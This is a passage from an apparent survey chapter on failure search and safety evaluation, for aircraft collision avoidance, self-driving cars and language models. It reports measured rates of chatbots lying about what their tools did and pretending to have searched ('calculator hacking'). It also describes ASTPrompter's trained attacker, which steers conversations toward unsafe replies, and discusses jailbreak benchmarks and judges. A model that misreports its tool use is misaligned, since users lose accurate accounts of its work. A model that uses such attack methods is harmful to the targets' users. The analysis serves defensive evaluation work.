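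If D_Y is the distribution of prefixes h from the old model's deployment, the forecast for a kind of misbehaviour c is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \Pr_{h\sim D_Y,\; a\sim X(h)}\left[\,a \text{ shows } c\,\right]$$

where a is the new model's reply. The arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. The developer wants to know r_c(X), the rate once X is in service and people are talking to X itself. The two can differ because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. After the release, the researchers apply the same measurement to real conversations and compare.

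Replaying only one reply is a simplification, since a different answer from X might have changed what the user said next. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and all API traffic. The resulting rates therefore describe only part of consumer ChatGPT, and a bank that builds an assistant on the API cannot assume that they apply to its customers. Because attachments were excluded, the study also provides little evidence about how models behave when they read long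 documents from strangers.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by replaying conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. They revised the simulation after the release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the real results. Four of the 20 show how much the quality varied, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
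|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Across this release and the two before it, forecast and real rates still had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

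This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates of different misbehaviours are already far apart. A harder test is whether the simulation beats the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, which favours the simple guess. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation came closer for eight. A developer would care most about these, since a forecast is of little use when the rate stays the same.

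### When people change what they ask

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations with an older model, so some of the error may come from a change in what people asked. Williams and colleagues separated this from other causes with an additional replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. They measured the gap between two rates by dividing the larger by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the true rate both count as an error of 2.

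If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a different rate when replayed on its own prefixes than in real use, the difference comes from the replay conditions, such as tools that behave differently. If its rate on its own prefixes differs from its rate on GPT-5.2's, the difference comes from the prefixes. With perfect replay conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The biggest misses, including calculator hacking, appear to come mainly from the replay conditions, which OpenAI has since tried to improve by simulating tools more faithfully.

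This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use old conversations as an input distribution, but it covers only a small change between models. Both belonged to the same series and served the same product. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from mid-March. The 2.5 is the worst figure among 20 categories in one release, and the next release could have a worse one.

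The input distribution also changes while a single model is deployed. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that they typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so user behaviour may not explain all of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, which protects against seasonal effects, but later suspected that the most recent conversations would have worked better.

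A developer can easily solve part of this problem by recording the failure rate for each use separately. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2 of every 100,000 conversations about programming and 30 of every 100,000 about health. If 5% of conversations are about health and the rest are about programming, the overall rate is 3.4 per 100,000. If the share about health rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 7.6. The developer can calculate this without another test, just as Wiesbrock's testers could have corrected their results for the true ratio of dogs to cats.

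Reweighting fails when people start doing something that no earlier conversation includes. If a chatbot gains the ability to send email, hardly any of the old prefixes will contain a request to send one, and a replay could find no misdirected emails for that reason alone. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new connections to outside services and world events among the things that could shift the distribution, and warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. Car makers face a similar problem when they enter a new city, but they can first send cars with human drivers to record the traffic, whereas a developer cannot record how people will use a tool that does not exist yet.

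### Forecasts without private logs

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's traffic as the company can. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Rahn and colleagues also used. WildChat's creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have anonymised transcripts published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

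The WildChat forecasts differed from the real rates after release by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. With a typical error, a WildChat forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would mean a real rate of about 4 or about 24. This is too coarse to decide whether a model meets a strict limit, but good enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

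Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they cannot read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could read when judging misbehaviour such as lying. Without the reasoning, the average WildChat error for such misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Conversations up to three years old work surprisingly well, possibly because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and so may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies. That would limit the result. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility and ask other developers to run the same test. They also say that the result for chat would need separate validation for agents. An outsider who obtains a forecast from WildChat still cannot check it, because the real rates come from OpenAI's logs.

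### Written domains for language models

Some researchers have proposed writing an operational design domain for language models, as engineers do for cars. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

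Khlaaf's scheme has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the system components that can lead to harm, legally protected characteristics such as age or religion, and the assets at stake. An assessor lists the hazards of each combination. This is a good way to avoid overlooking something, but the categories do not set a clear boundary as a speed limit does. For example, a question about sleeping pills might concern health, a crime novel or both. Khlaaf defines the risk of a hazard as its probability times its severity, but how to find the probability is outside the scope of the paper. The scheme can therefore divide up the inputs, but the developer still needs logs to weight them.

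For agents, the boundary can be sharper. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define the domain as a certified subset of all the states of the world that the agent can reach. Three of its dimensions resemble those for cars: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The other two cover authorisation rules and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, the agent also has an *autonomy envelope*

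$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{w}) = (L, \Pi, H)$$

where ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a medical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is badly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed.

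A program can check whether a tool is on a list far more reliably than whether a message is about health, so Π is the most useful part of the proposal for software agents. Π also reduces what a failure search has to cover, as in the earlier example of an agent that cannot send email. The rest of the proposal depends on a correct estimate of the state of the world, and Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to keep the guarantees when conditions drift from those at certification.

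Developers also have to enforce a written domain. A driving company can keep its cars in the garage when it rains, but a bank can't stop customers from asking its assistant about medicine. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models assigned a narrow purpose refuse requests outside it. Every model fell well short of reliable, although reminders in the prompt helped substantially. The developer of a banking assistant has to either count medical questions as part of the input distribution, or put a separate filter in front of the model and test how many medical questions get through.

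## Failure search as a sequence of decisions

A crash takes several seconds to develop, and a conversation can go wrong over several messages, so the effect of each input depends on the earlier ones. Most of the searches described so far don't use this. The tool that Dreossi and colleagues used chose a speed and a distance before each run, and EvoTox rewrote a single opening question. A search can instead choose each input after observing how the system responded to the last one. *Adaptive stress testing*, a method from aviation, works this way. It looks for the most likely failure, so it needs an input distribution like those in the previous section.

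### Disturbances as actions

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of someone who makes a series of decisions and collects rewards. The tester makes the decisions and acts as an adversary to the system under test.

The *state* s is the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian. The *action* is the disturbance x that the tester picks for the next moment, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace or a sensor error. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the car react and produces the next state. As in the Markov chain that Yan and colleagues used for traffic, only the present state matters, so the tester can ignore earlier states.

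The *reward* tells the search what to aim for:

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

R_E is zero or a positive bonus. The miss distance d measures how far the run stayed from failing, so a search that hasn't yet caused a collision can still learn that missing by one metre is better than missing by twenty. The last line uses p(x | s), the probability of the disturbance in that situation. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest sum is also the most probable.

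Some invented numbers for a three-step run show how the parts work together.

| What the pedestrian does | Probability of each step | Whole run | Sum of logs | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts towards the car three times | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | Yes |
| Leaps forward, then walks normally | 0.0001, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.000025 | −10.6 | Yes |
| Walks normally throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.1 | No |

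The drift is 40 times as likely as the leap, so the search should return the drift. But the uneventful walk is more likely than either. If the penalty for ending without a collision were only 1, the walk would score −3.1, the highest of the three. With a penalty of 10,000, it scores below both collisions. The penalty therefore has to be larger than any difference in log-probability that could arise between runs.

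In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. They also warn that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

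### Near-collisions between aircraft

Testers can't see the state of many simulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee and colleagues a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototype was a compiled program with hidden internal memory.

They worked around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, called a *seed*. At each step, the tester picks a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres from the usual distribution and reports how probable the draw was. The same list of seeds always recreates the same encounter, so the list can be used in place of the hidden state.

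The algorithm that picks the seeds is *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree in which every branch is a seed, and at each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Q is the average total reward that followed from this seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, and n is how often the search has taken this branch. The constant c controls how much weight rarely tried branches get. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update Q along the path. Since it could never try all the seeds, it limits the branches at each point to about 0.5 × N^0.85, or 25 after 100 visits. It also records the best complete run so far.

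The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with up to 50 steps and 2,000 simulated runs for each. A statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US airspace supplied the starting positions and the pilots' manoeuvres. The simulated pilots followed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of these encounters and in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. With the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

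In several of these cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay, so a pilot who then obeyed the instruction to climb flew towards the other plane. In some encounters with three aircraft, the system gave all three the same instruction, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and the messages contradicted one another. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

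The 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers picked starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. One of the altitude crossings has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which helps to rank runs but is not the probability of an event. The ranking also depends on the pilot model. Lee and colleagues think that this model makes sudden dives towards another aircraft too common, because ACAS X warns pilots early about nearby traffic and the simulator leaves those warnings out.

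They also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. Two simulators, one for each system, run side by side on the same seeds. The reward rises when ACAS X fails and falls when TCAS does. The search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. It found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 starting situations. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22 situations. This agrees with much larger random simulations in which ACAS X was safer. A developer of language models could use the same design to look for conversations in which a new release fails and the previous one does not.

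### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step, the tester sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car follows a simple driving model that ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

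One study compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, which here trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
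| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search every time. One reason is that a single seed determines everything at once in tree search, so the search can't make one pedestrian walk normally while changing the other's path. It also can't set the sensor error to exactly zero. Recalculating tree search's rewards without sensor error raised them to −71, −15 and −104, still below those of reinforcement learning.

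The evidence that reinforcement learning is more efficient than tree search is weaker. Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search needed, but 43% in the scenario with the pedestrian 4 metres away. They multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. In the 4-metre scenario, a single tree search found a collision in about 18,500 steps, while reinforcement learning took 800,000. The reinforcement learning network also had access to the simulator's state, which tree search did not.

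The collision with a reward of −1.7 is the most useful to a designer. The pedestrian keeps walking, and the car hits them because it ignored them until they stepped off the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian moves towards the car, and the researchers blame the pedestrian. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal rule for fault.

These rewards are not true log-probabilities. The pedestrian model is a hand-set bell curve centred on walking straight ahead. The reward at each step is −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between the pedestrian's action and the expected one. Under a bell curve, the log-probability falls in proportion to M². Three steps of one standard deviation each are therefore about 20 times as likely as one jerk of three standard deviations. But their total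 reward is −2.1, against −1.4 for the jerk, so the search would favour the jerk.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, use −M instead, which makes the two tie. Their main contribution is a network that remembers its earlier actions, so it no longer needs to see the simulator's state. They also trained it on random starting positions and speeds, with the car between about 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk, so that one network can search the whole range.

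### The same search in a conversation

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the attacker model's next message, and the target model's reply completes the step. The failure oracle is Llama Guard 3, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe.

With s for the text so far, a for the attacker's message and s′ for the reply, the reward is

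$$R = \alpha\,U(s') + \zeta\,U(a,s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)}{\text{len}(a)}$$

U is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1. The first term scores the reply alone, and the second scores the message and reply together, because they can be harmful in combination even if each is harmless alone. The third term is the average log-probability per token that the target model assigns to the attacker's message. It equals minus the logarithm of the message's perplexity, so more predictable text scores higher. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts.

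This reward differs from the aircraft version in two ways. It lacks the large penalty that makes finding a failure the top priority, so a bland but very predictable message can outscore a successful one if γ is high enough. It also averages over tokens instead of summing, so a long message can score as well as a short one even though the exact long message is far less probable.

The researchers start each conversation from a comment in a public collection of Reddit conversations, after removing any that the classifier rates as probably unsafe. The attacker writes two alternative messages, and the target replies to both. The attacker then writes two alternative messages to continue each of the two resulting conversations, and the process repeats until the conversations have three turns. One Reddit comment yields one pair of messages in the first turn, two in the second and four in the third,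 or seven pairs in all. The researchers use the reward to determine which message in each pair is better.

The pairs train the attacker through *identity preference optimisation*, which minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}{p_\theta(y^-)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here y⁺ is the better message and y⁻ the worse one, p_θ is the attacker in training and p_ref is the model it started from. The fraction measures how much training has shifted the attacker towards the better message. The loss is smallest when the logarithm of this shift reaches a fixed value set by β, so training doesn't push the attacker any further, which helps it keep writing fluent text. After each round, the researchers build new trees with the improved attacker, since the best attacks change as it learns.

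The experiment compared the trained attacker with four other sources of messages, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and held-out Reddit comments as starting points.

| Source of the messages | Replies rated unsafe | Mean log-perplexity of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter (γ = 0.25) | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts that tend to draw toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 5.7% | 4.42 |
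| Messages people wrote to provoke chatbots | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 3.07 |

The attacker elicited unsafe replies by bringing up politics, sex or profanity, usually by the third turn. The researchers varied γ and found a trade-off, since training for unsafe replies alone led to more surprising messages. Within any one method's output, however, less surprising messages tended to succeed more often.

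The targets were models without safety tuning, which continue a text instead of answering as an assistant that can refuse, so the 39% doesn't apply to chatbots. That figure also comes from one random seed. The same attacker and target gave a mean unsafety score of 0.43 in this experiment and 0.23 in another, and the paper does not explain the gap.

The transfer results also cast doubt on what the success rate measures. An attacker trained on Mistral 7B got mean unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 against all four models that Hardy and colleagues tested, while one trained on TinyLlama never got above 0.07 against any of them. Since the score depended much more on the attacker than on the target, it is little help in judging which target is safer.

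The attacks may be more useful as training data. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an old model with no safety measures, to prefer ordinary text to the attacker's messages. Its mean unsafety score against the TinyLlama attacker then fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

### Likely for the model, unlikely for the user

The aircraft study took the pilots' behaviour from radar recordings, which are independent of ACAS X. ASTPrompter instead takes the probability of each test message from the target model itself. The term p_target(a | s) is the chance that the target would write the message, whereas a developer needs the chance that a user would.

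| | Aircraft | Crosswalk | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pilots' next manoeuvres, through a seed | Pedestrian's acceleration, sensor errors | Attacker's next message |
| Failure | Aircraft too close | Collision | Reply rated unsafe |
| Source of the probabilities | Radar recordings | Bell curve set by hand | The target model |

The gap between the two probabilities can be very large. Messages that people wrote had a mean log-perplexity of 4.28, compared with 3.07 for text from the untrained model. Over 20 tokens, a difference of 1.21 per token makes the human message about 30 billion times less likely by this measure. Part of the gap comes from how the texts were produced. The people were trying to provoke a chatbot, so their messages are not typical, and the researchers sampled the model's text with settings that favour its most probable words. But Hardy and colleagues acknowledge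 that human-written prompts have higher perplexity than text the model generates.

The measure also changes with the target model, even when users write the same way. Messages from the attacker trained on Llama had a mean log-perplexity of 3.17 when Llama was the target and 2.07 when Qwen 7B was. A developer who replaced Llama with Qwen 7B would wrongly conclude that the attacks had become more likely.

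There are uses for which the target's own probability is the right one. Hardy and colleagues wanted examples for making models safer during pre-training, when a model learns to continue text of every kind. A model that writes long passages without a user is partly responding to its own words, and ASTPrompter looks for passages that it could drift into. Low perplexity also gets attacks past filters that block strange-looking strings. For a chatbot, a better choice would be a separate model of user messages:

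$$\log p_{\text{user}}(a\mid s) \quad\text{in place of}\quad \log p_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)$$

The query generator of Rahn and colleagues is a step in this direction, but a search over several turns also needs a model of how users respond to what the chatbot has just told them.

### Perturbing what a planner reads

Some researchers use language models to plan for cars and robots. The model reads a text description of the scene and chooses an action. Its inputs come from sensors, so a tester can vary them much as they would in a driving simulator.

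In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested models that drive on a simulated highway by choosing to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The tester has nine actions. It can choose a cautious or an aggressive instruction, remove any of four kinds of sensor reading, remove the example decisions from the prompt, add sensor noise, or shuffle the order of the details. These combine into 240 prompts for each scene.

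For each prompt, the researchers sampled five decisions from the model and gave the set an undesirability score U. One version of U is the entropy of the decisions, which is 0 if all five agree and 1 if all five differ. Another is based on how badly the decisions would turn out on the road. The reward for each perturbation is the change it causes:

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k)$$

These changes add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel, so the order of the perturbations does not affect the total. The scene also stays frozen at one moment, so the "steps" are successive edits to a prompt instead of events in time. Tree search here explores a list of 240 settings, which is an easier problem than the aircraft encounters.

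Chakraborty and colleagues took 20 scenes for each model and compared a search that covered nearly all the settings with two that covered about a quarter. With entropy as the score, the nearly complete search found three or more different decisions among the five in 61% of settings for Llama 3.2 3B, 53% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3.0 8B. The two smaller searches gave similar shares, and the researchers conclude that a partial search is an efficient substitute for a full one. But 60 settings picked at random would give about the same shares on average, and a search that was good at finding such settings should have found a higher share.

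The reward includes no probabilities. The researchers note that it penalises the loss of every sensor equally, even if some fail more often than others, and suggest adding a probability term. Without one, the method finds prompts that confuse the planner but can't rank them by how often a car would produce them.

### Random replies and remembered conversations

Adaptive stress testing through seeds works because replaying the seeds recreates the same run. According to Koren and Kochenderfer, this requires that the tester control all the randomness in the simulation and that the system under test always react the same way to the same inputs. A chatbot that samples its words violates the second requirement unless the tester also controls its random numbers.

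A Markov decision process can handle random outcomes, so the framework survives. What changes is the meaning of "most likely failure". If h is the conversation before each turn, a is the user's message and r is the reply, a conversation of T turns has the probability

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{\text{user}}(a_t\mid h_t)\;p_{\text{target}}(r_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

In this formula the target's own probability has a proper place, as the chance of its reply.

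Suppose that 4% of users send message A, to which the model replies dangerously 5% of the time. Another 0.1% send message B, to which it replies dangerously 90% of the time. Message A then leads to dangerous replies for 0.2% of users, and message B for 0.09%. But a search that tries each message once has a 95% chance of recording A as safe, and will probably report B as the most likely failure. The tester would have to send A 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous reply.

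Chakraborty and colleagues handle randomness by storing the five decisions for each prompt and reusing them whenever the search returns to it. This makes the search repeatable, but it also makes any sampling error permanent. If a prompt leads to a dangerous decision 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples will include it, and the search will then treat that prompt as harmless.

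Randomness can also make a search look better than it is. Lee and colleagues' algorithm keeps the best run it has seen, which is safe when a replay gives the same result. With a chatbot, the best run may have been a fluke. If a search tries 1,000 messages that each cause a failure 1% of the time, it will find about ten failures, but each of those messages will still cause a failure only 1% of the time when retried. Testers should rerun every failure with fresh samples before reporting it.

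The whole conversation serves as the state, much as the list of seeds did for ACAS X. Memory is easier to deal with in one respect, because a tester can usually return to any point in a conversation by giving the model the transcript up to there, while the aircraft simulator had to replay every encounter from the start. The tester can therefore try several continuations of the same conversation without generating the earlier turns again.

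The number of continuations grows quickly, however. ASTPrompter's tree has seven pairs of messages after three turns and would have 1,023 after ten. Two alternatives per turn is already very few. A longer search has to abandon most branches early, which requires some way of estimating, before any failure occurs, which conversations are likely to lead to one.

Tree search and reinforcement learning can do this because they credit an early step with what happens later. In the aircraft study, a gentle turn at the start gets a high Q value if it leads to a near-collision 30 seconds later. ASTPrompter searches conversations of several turns, but it ranks each pair of messages only by the reply that immediately follows. A harmless question that sets up a bad answer two turns later therefore gets no credit. An attacker trained on the total reward for the conversation could learn to use early messages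 that lead to a failure later, but it would need more training data, since training would have to identify which messages caused the failure.

Some AI agents also keep notes between conversations or change files as they work, so the transcript doesn't capture the full state. Two conversations with the same transcript so far can then continue differently. Lee and colleagues' method requires a function that resets the simulator to the same starting point before every run. For an agent, this means restoring its notes, files and accounts. Otherwise, a failure may depend on something left over from an earlier attack and be impossible to reproduce.

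## Deciding what counts as a failure

Every search so far has relied on a *failure oracle*, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues could use two distances, which their aircraft simulator measured exactly. ASTPrompter had to use a classifier, which makes mistakes. Most searches also use the oracle, or a related score, to choose where to look next, so a flaw in it affects which failures they find as well as how many they count.

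### Scoring a run against a formula

Dreossi and colleagues wrote their braking requirement in signal temporal logic, which builds formulas from comparisons such as "the gap is at least 2 metres". Time operators specify whether a comparison must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

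A run either satisfies such a formula or it doesn't, but the robustness score also shows by how much. For "the gap always stays at least 2 metres", the score is the smallest margin over the whole run:

$$\rho = \min_t\,(\text{gap}(t) - 2)$$

Suppose the gap must always be at least 2 metres. If it is 6, then 3.5, then 2.4 metres, the margins are 4, 1.5 and 0.4, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.4. If the last gap is 1.5 metres instead, the score is −0.5 and the run is a failure. "Always" takes the smallest margin because a single violation breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the largest because meeting the requirement once is enough.

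Like the miss distance in adaptive stress testing, the score can guide a search before it has found any failure. The search can make small changes to the run that scored 0.4 and keep those that lower the score.

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods that use the score to test a simulated automatic transmission, whose inputs are the throttle and the brake. Two standard optimisers chose the inputs for a whole run and received one score at the end. Two reinforcement learning methods received a reward of exp(−ρ) − 1 after every step, where ρ is the margin at that moment. Under this formula, the rewards for the three gaps above would be −0.98, −0.78 and −0.33, and the reward for a gap of 1.5 metres would be +0.65.

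Each method had 20 attempts at each requirement, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. For the requirement that the car never exceed a certain speed, the reinforcement learning methods found a violation in 65% and 100% of attempts, and the optimisers found none. But for the requirement about staying in first gear after shifting into it, one of the optimisers did best, finding a violation in 85% of attempts, and one of the reinforcement learning methods found one in only 10%. Akazaki and colleagues suspect that this is because a gear is either engaged or not, so the score doesn't change gradually in a way the search can follow.

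The score has two known defects, both because it counts only the worst moment. First, it ignores changes at other moments. In the example above, shortening the middle gap from 3.5 to 2.5 metres makes the run more dangerous, but the score stays at 0.4. Second, the score is not smooth. Its slope changes abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst one, which causes trouble for methods that follow slopes. Some researchers therefore replace the minimum with a smooth approximation.

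Signals with large values can also dominate the score. For the near mid-air collisions in the aircraft study, the margin at any moment is

$$\max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100)$$

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances. For aircraft 700 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet vertically, it is 200. Bringing them to the same altitude would leave it at 200, so the search gets no credit for doing so. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 and 1.5, and now the search works on the altitude. Corso and colleagues note that rescaling requires knowing the range of each signal, which the tester may not know beforehand. They also mention a method that scores each signal separately and lets an algorithm pick which score to lower in each round.

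### Collisions that the car did not cause

A precise definition of failure can still be the wrong one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the absurd example of a tester who defines misbehaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". "The car hits a pedestrian" is a far better definition, but it has a similar problem. In the crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, some of the collisions happened because the pedestrian moved towards the car.

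Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added a formal rule for fault, taken from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS is a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. It starts from a minimum safe distance. For a car at speed v approaching someone who is standing still, this is

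$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

where τ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration the rules allow during that time, and b is the braking they then demand. With the study's settings, a car at 25 mph needs 9.1 metres. When two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, each has to respond properly, which for the car mainly means braking hard enough. The researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

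They trained a search with each definition, drew 1,000 runs from each search and kept those that ended in a collision. With the plain definition, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision, and was at fault in a much smaller number. With the RSS definition, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical collision from the plain search, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. In one from the RSS search, the car fails to stop for someone who steps out in front of it because of sensor noise, a problem engineers can address.

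Some of the improvement follows automatically from the new definition, which excludes blameless collisions. The number of blameless collisions that the old definition counted as failures is more informative. RSS can classify the car's behaviour as improper only once a collision is imminent, so it doesn't count approaching a busy crosswalk too fast as improper. The researchers set the response time to zero because the simulated car reacts without delay. With a response time of one second, the safe distance at 25 mph would be 22 metres instead of 9.1, and the car would be at fault in more collisions.

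This rule does not carry over to language models. A user's bad intentions do not excuse a model the way a pedestrian's recklessness can excuse a car, because the model's developer trained it to refuse such users. Testers of language models still make the same kind of mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an evaluation that tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Its developers reported that attacks on two OpenAI models succeeded more than 80% of the time for political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

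### Classifiers and language models as judges

No formula can measure the harm in a paragraph of text, so testers mostly use automated judges. Some are classifiers trained to label replies, and others are general language models given grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with human labels on 596 replies. A judge's *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the number of harmful replies, about 270 of the 596 (45%).

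| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, instructed to grade | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to grade | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed to grade | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The three instructed models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well do better. But the spread on identical replies is far wider than Wan and colleagues found among their evaluators.

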